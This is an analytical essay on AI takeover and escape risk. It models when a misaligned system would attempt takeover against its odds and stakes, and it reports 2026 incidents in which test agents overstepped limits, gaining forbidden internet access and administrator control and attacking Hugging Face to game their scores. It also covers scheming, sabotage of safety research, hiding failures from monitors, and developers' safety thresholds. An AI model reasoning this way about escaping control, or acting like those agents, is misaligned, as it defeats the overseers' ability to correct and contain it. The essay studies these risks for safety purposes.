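| What the system expects if it behaves | B | Chance of success above which it makes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| It will keep doing work that it finds fairly satisfying | 25 | 45% |
| A successor with the same goals will have a 90% chance of taking over | 70 | 90% |
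| There is an even chance of such a successor, and otherwise it gets nothing | 35 | 55% |
| A successor with unrelated goals will replace it, and it gets nothing | 0 | 20% |
| Its developer will change its goals, which it considers as bad as a failed attempt | −20 | 0% |

The 70 comes from the successor's own prospects, 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20. A system with a 30% chance of success would wait in the first three cases and make an attempt in the last two. It would be indifferent if it thought there was a one-in-seven chance of a successor that shared its goals.

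So a system's expectations about its successors can lead it either to wait or to act early despite poor odds. The early failures Barak describes are more likely if goals change from one generation to the next, while the long period without failures that Greenblatt describes is more likely if goals stay the same. Progress in alignment might even provoke an attempt, since a misaligned system has little to gain by waiting if it expects its developer to correct the misalignment.

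Deterrence can also reduce what people learn. If the system's loss from failure in the fourth case rose from 20 to 40, it would need a 33% chance of success, instead of 20%, before making an attempt. With a 30% chance it would now behave, and people would not see a failed attempt that might have warned them. If its chance was still rising, deterrence would only delay the attempt until it was more likely to work.

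The framework also shows how behaviour can change suddenly when capability grows smoothly. Someone in the 2025 discussion imagined an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and that acts when it reaches 23%. On day 22, its behaviour would still give no warning. If its developer could make it overestimate its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was still 18%. The developer would probably catch it and could then run experiments on it. But an 18% risk of losing control of the world is a very high risk to take for an experiment, and the developer might still not know how to fix the problem.

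Carlsmith argues that much of the traditional case for AI risk assumes a takeover so easy that these trade-offs disappear. If p is 99%, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. If the system also has many routes to takeover, it can probably find one that it has no inhibitions about. With I at zero, it would attempt a takeover unless its best alternative was worth at least 98.8 out of 100. Carlsmith knows of no equally clean argument that weaker systems would seek power, though he becomes more concerned as takeover becomes easier.

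People disagree widely about B. One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that an AI would put almost no value on any future that left people in control, because its values would hardly overlap with theirs. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI could get very rich by trading lawfully with people, and that this might be better for it than even an easy takeover. His argument seems reasonable for an AI that can own property and expects people to respect its rights for a long time, but it doesn't apply to one that expects to be deleted soon.

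Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes offering such a system something better, partly to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs later. In return, the system would stop sabotaging safety research and capability tests, and might reveal security flaws or the signals AIs use to collude. According to the paper, the best candidates are systems that are unlikely to take over or to create a successor that shares their interests and can take over. In the table's fourth case, a deal worth 40 would raise the required chance of success from 20% to 60%. A deal might also let researchers study a schemer they would otherwise never have caught.

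### The incidents of 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 looked much like Barak's prediction, as the failures grew from forbidden internet access in May to the attack on Hugging Face in July. People noticed these failures, survived them and changed their security and monitoring in response.

The incidents are weaker evidence that failures grow as models become more capable. The escalation took only a few weeks, so much of it probably came from agents finding new openings and building on earlier ones. Some failures also went unnoticed for a while in the outside world, where Barak expects people to notice what they miss in the laboratory. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its models' break-ins, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

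The incidents are harder to compare with Greenblatt's case. Every known failure comes from a system that could not hide it or did not try, so a list of known failures cannot show whether other systems are hiding failures. Apollo's tests have the same problem, since Astra may have misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol only because it recognised the test.

Researchers could learn more by applying new monitoring tools to old records. If a tool built in 2027 found deliberate deception in 2026 transcripts that monitors then had missed, some systems must already have been above X for those monitors. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing old test runs, though it was looking for unauthorised access, not hidden motives.

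The compromise of 19 July comes closest to the outcome Kokotajlo did not expect. Agents gained administrator control of some of their developer's infrastructure, and the developer caught them and stopped the test. But Kokotajlo meant an AI that schemes against its developer. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test mostly wanted a passing score, rarely thought about hiding from people, and never controlled the whole data centre.

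Carlsmith also applies his framework to bids for power smaller than a takeover, and it helps explain why the agents took such risks so openly. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any model, so honest work offered them little and B was low. Their ethical doubts were seldom strong enough to stop them. The failure they worried about was a bad mark from an automatic scorer, so they had little reason to fear discovery by people. A system that wanted lasting control would have much to lose if people discovered it, and might have waited.

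In 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin significantly harmful scheming, though OpenAI expected that potential to grow. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict this, because it happened during internal testing and the agents hid little from people.

Kokotajlo would be wrong if an AI knowingly deceived its developer to serve its own longer-term goals, used a captured data centre or its developer's trust to go further, and then got caught. Investigators would need evidence of its motive, such as reasoning about how to keep control or repeated attempts to mislead staff. Several such cases would also give people the practice at controlling powerful schemers that Kokotajlo doubts they will get. A year without such a case would be only weak evidence for his view, because there would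 also be none if no AI was scheming.

### Close and distant thresholds

Suppose people need six months to notice a failure, find its cause, change their methods and check that the change works. In the earlier calculation with a doubling time of 4 months, the system passed its developer's fixed security after 12 months and could defeat humanity unaided by AI after about 40. That leaves about 28 months, enough for four rounds of learning. With a doubling time of 2 months, people would have only about 14 months, enough for two rounds.

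If the developer's security were worth 500 instead of 8, the system would not get past it until month 36. The developer would be safer for two more years, but only four months would separate the first escape from the point at which the system could defeat humanity, too little time for even one round. Strong security therefore makes it more important to study failed escape attempts, which may reveal as much about a system's goals as successful ones.

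A long gap is useful only while people can see what is going wrong. If, in month 18, the system in the first example became able to hide its failures, people would have six months of useful evidence after its first escape, then 22 months in which they learned little and probably became more confident.

People also have to act on what they see. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had administrator access to a shared service. Barak's co-author expected commercial pressure to make this problem worse. Companies may tolerate more misbehaviour from a model as its work becomes more valuable, and they have an incentive to train away visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. The same researcher doubted that a company could safely wait for real-world failures when its model was close to fully automating AI research.

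Another participant asked Barak for the least worrying event that would lead to a pause in development. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but only after the model had broken into another company. The forbidden internet access in May and the administrator access in June had not led OpenAI to stop it.

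## The comparisons written into developers' and governments' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In these thresholds, the companies compare their systems with well-defended software, what attackers could do a few years ago, their own monitoring, or past rates of progress. Hardly any of the thresholds concern whether a system could defeat the world. Anthropic also compares itself with its competitors when it decides whether it has to wait.

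### Astra and well-defended software

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a model can reach this level in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's stated reason for Astra's rating was of the first kind, and the company added that the model needs the right tools and access.

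OpenAI's High level, one below Critical, involves much the same defences. Its description mentions working exploits against "well-defended systems", or meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. Critical differs mainly in how many systems the model can break into and how little a person has to do. A model could therefore move from High to Critical by becoming more independent, even if it never defeated a stronger defence. GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed at High.

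OpenAI's wording specifies an actor, the opposition it faces and an outcome, but not a probability of success or how long defenders have to respond. The response time matters because defenders can use the same model. Suppose a model can break into 40 of 100 hardened systems, and its developer gives the systems' owners two months' early access. If they use it to fix the flaws in 35 of the 40, the model can break into only five. That may no longer count as "many", so the model's rating could fall.

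Other owners may not install the fixes. Systems without the fixes no longer count as hardened, so they drop out of the comparison, although an attacker would probably attack them first. They might be in more danger than before, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

The Critical level also compares Astra mainly with other people's defences. In 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The Decoder reported that the framework put autonomous replication, sandbagging and the bypassing of safety mechanisms in a separate group of risks that the company could not yet understand or test well. A system would need those abilities to get past its overseers and its developer's security.

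The cyber rating still affected OpenAI's own defences. In August, OpenAI cited early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. That seems sensible, since a model that can break into many well-protected systems can probably escape containment too.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The version described here took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

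| Threshold | Who acts | What Anthropic or OpenAI compares them with | Outcome that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cyber level | A model with little or no human help | The defences of hardened systems | Working exploits for many systems, or a complete new attack |
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with basic technical training, using a model | The same people without its help | A chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
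| Anthropic: new weapons | A well-funded team using a model | The same team with only the AI of 2023 | A new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
| Anthropic: sabotage | An AI system that people rely on heavily | The company's monitoring and other controls | Lasting damage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Anthropic: automated research | AI systems doing research | The company's research staff, or its earlier rate of progress | Replacing the staff, or doubling the rate |

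For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the design of the weapon to its use. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "without the model" could mean a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023. Under that reading, a developer could not justify releasing a model in 2027 by pointing out that one from 2026 was just as helpful.

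This fixes the attackers' other tools but not the defences against them, as does the 2021 date in OpenAI's biological threshold. With better public health, fewer pathogens could match COVID-19, so the new-weapons threshold is partly fixed and partly relative.

The sabotage threshold is the closest of the four to a rule about losing control of AI. It applies to systems that people rely on, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately good at acting alone and at deception. Anthropic could bring such a system back below the threshold by removing its access, without changing the model. For now, the company expects the danger mostly inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

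For this threshold, the system's opponents are the staff and tools that could notice the sabotage. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, which makes this threshold nearly the same as the oversight threshold. A system could reach it while rival systems and governments were still easily strong enough to stop that system.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research without reference to an opponent. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as before and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

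"Twice as fast" means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that pace would give an 81-fold increase in a year, and the doubling time would fall from about 3.8 months to 1.9. These figures measure the resources and efficiency of training, not power over an opponent. But if capability sped up as much, the effect on overseers would be serious. In the earlier calculation, a similar change raised a system's advantage over overseers with a four-month-old model from 2 to 4.

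Anthropic compares current progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on some index, but progress has become harder and the rate without AI would now be 6. If AI raises the rate to 12, it has doubled the pace, but progress is only 1.2 times the fastest earlier rate, so the threshold isn't met. At 20 points a year, it could be. Anthropic added this clarification in July because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is weak evidence of that. It conceded that the threshold had been difficult to define.

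The research threshold has also been difficult to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of it, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had done so was becoming harder and more subjective. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

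METR's estimate of a rough doubling, described earlier, is close to the limit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on benchmark scores alone, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. The estimate depends on which models are included. With only the public ones, thezvi thinks one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

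METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true ratio is higher. If the earlier period was unusually slow, as METR warns, the true ratio is lower. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. Even if accurate, that figure would not settle the question, because Anthropic's test concerns progress, not productivity.

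Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic agreed four days later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, but on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited to Zinner and a bot, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model, while the filing is about where the research is heading.

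### A lead long enough to pause

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that, regardless of what others did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research.

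*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Reaching a threshold used to trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A declaration now commits the company to less than it used to, and Anthropic has since declared that it met the research threshold.

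Anthropic still makes some promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold, but these promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

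Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, and all but one have excellent safeguards. Anthropic is one of the three careful companies and has no significant lead. Because the fourth company is careless, Anthropic also cannot say that all its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic can't find out what its competitors are doing, since both require good evidence about them.

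Whether the lead is the right thing to measure depends on the danger. A long lead could let one system overpower its rivals, so the policy calls for delay in roughly the right circumstances for that danger. But a system that can deceive its overseers is just as hard to catch when another company has a similar one. If three companies a month apart all have systems that could secretly sabotage their successors, none has a clear lead, and Anthropic's promise would not require it to delay.

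Anthropic can reply that stopping alone would leave two such systems instead of three and might not make the world any safer. Anthropic is then comparing the danger with what the rest of the world will do anyway, while a critic is comparing the system with the people who have to supervise it. The reply is strongest if Anthropic's safety research is valuable and depends on remaining among the leading developers. It is weaker if other companies would slow down in response.

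Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If catching up within a few months counts as "soon", the promise to delay while in the lead will hardly ever apply.

Anthropic nonetheless moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei called substantial, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. The policy has always left Anthropic free to pause for other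 reasons, but the company can also choose to end a voluntary pause.

### Many small steps

Anthropic's policy allows "marginal risk analysis", in which a developer argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Suppose that novices with no AI have a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and that a regulator blocks any model that raises the chance by more than 2 percentage points over the best tool already available. Two companies take turns releasing models, and each release adds 1.5 points. Every model passes. After ten releases the chance is 16%, although a single model that raised it from 1% to 16% would have failed. In symbols, if R₀ is the chance at the start and Rₙ is the chance after n releases, the test looks only at each Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, while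 the public has to live with their sum:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀ = 15 points

Each company can truthfully claim that it never added more than 1.5 points at a time, and neither is responsible for the total.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If the regulator compared every model with the original 1%, the second release would be 3 points above it and would fail. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for new weapons is fixed in this way, and so is its research threshold, because it refers to progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic instead compared each quarter's rate of progress with the previous quarter's, a 19% rise every quarter would double the pace within a year without any single quarter looking dramatic.

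But a fixed baseline can block a system that adds no risk. Suppose the chance is already 16% because anyone can download a model that gives novices that much help. A new developer's model gives them the same help but is also good at finding new medicines. The fixed test would block it, so patients would lose those medicines and the chance would still be 16%.

The objection is less convincing when the existing models are available only through their developers' websites. Those developers could still add filters, or a government could order them to withdraw the models, but each new supplier makes this harder. A new model that adds no risk when it is released may therefore keep the risk from falling later. Once people can freely download a dangerous model, nobody can recall it, and preventing the release of an equivalent one achieves much less.

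Anthropic tries to consider both figures. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. In the example, a company following these rules could still release the model, but it would have to discuss the 16% as well as its own 1.5 points.

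### One limit for every company

A single company cannot limit the total risk that several companies create, so both developers want rules that apply to every company. Amodei proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Under a common rule, the careful company in the earlier example would keep its reason to wait even when a careless one caught up.

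Altman and Brockman's proposal, described earlier, would limit how far AI may exceed people. They argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. According to InfoCom, a developer would pass the first limit mainly by showing that it can monitor its models' behaviour. This limit compares a model with its overseers. It differs from OpenAI's Critical cyber level because better-defended software elsewhere would not help a model pass.

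OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores on perplexity, the proposed measure of capability, are hard to compare across laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company has left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

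In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, so the comparisons OpenAI chose for its own thresholds still shape what it shows to regulators. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents where a law such as California's sets specific thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

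A common rule could change how well a developer has to guard its models. For the most capable ones, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, but it would adjust this to the strongest likely thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies and states that joined the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If a country with very capable hackers joined, developers could safely protect the same model less heavily as long as it stayed in.
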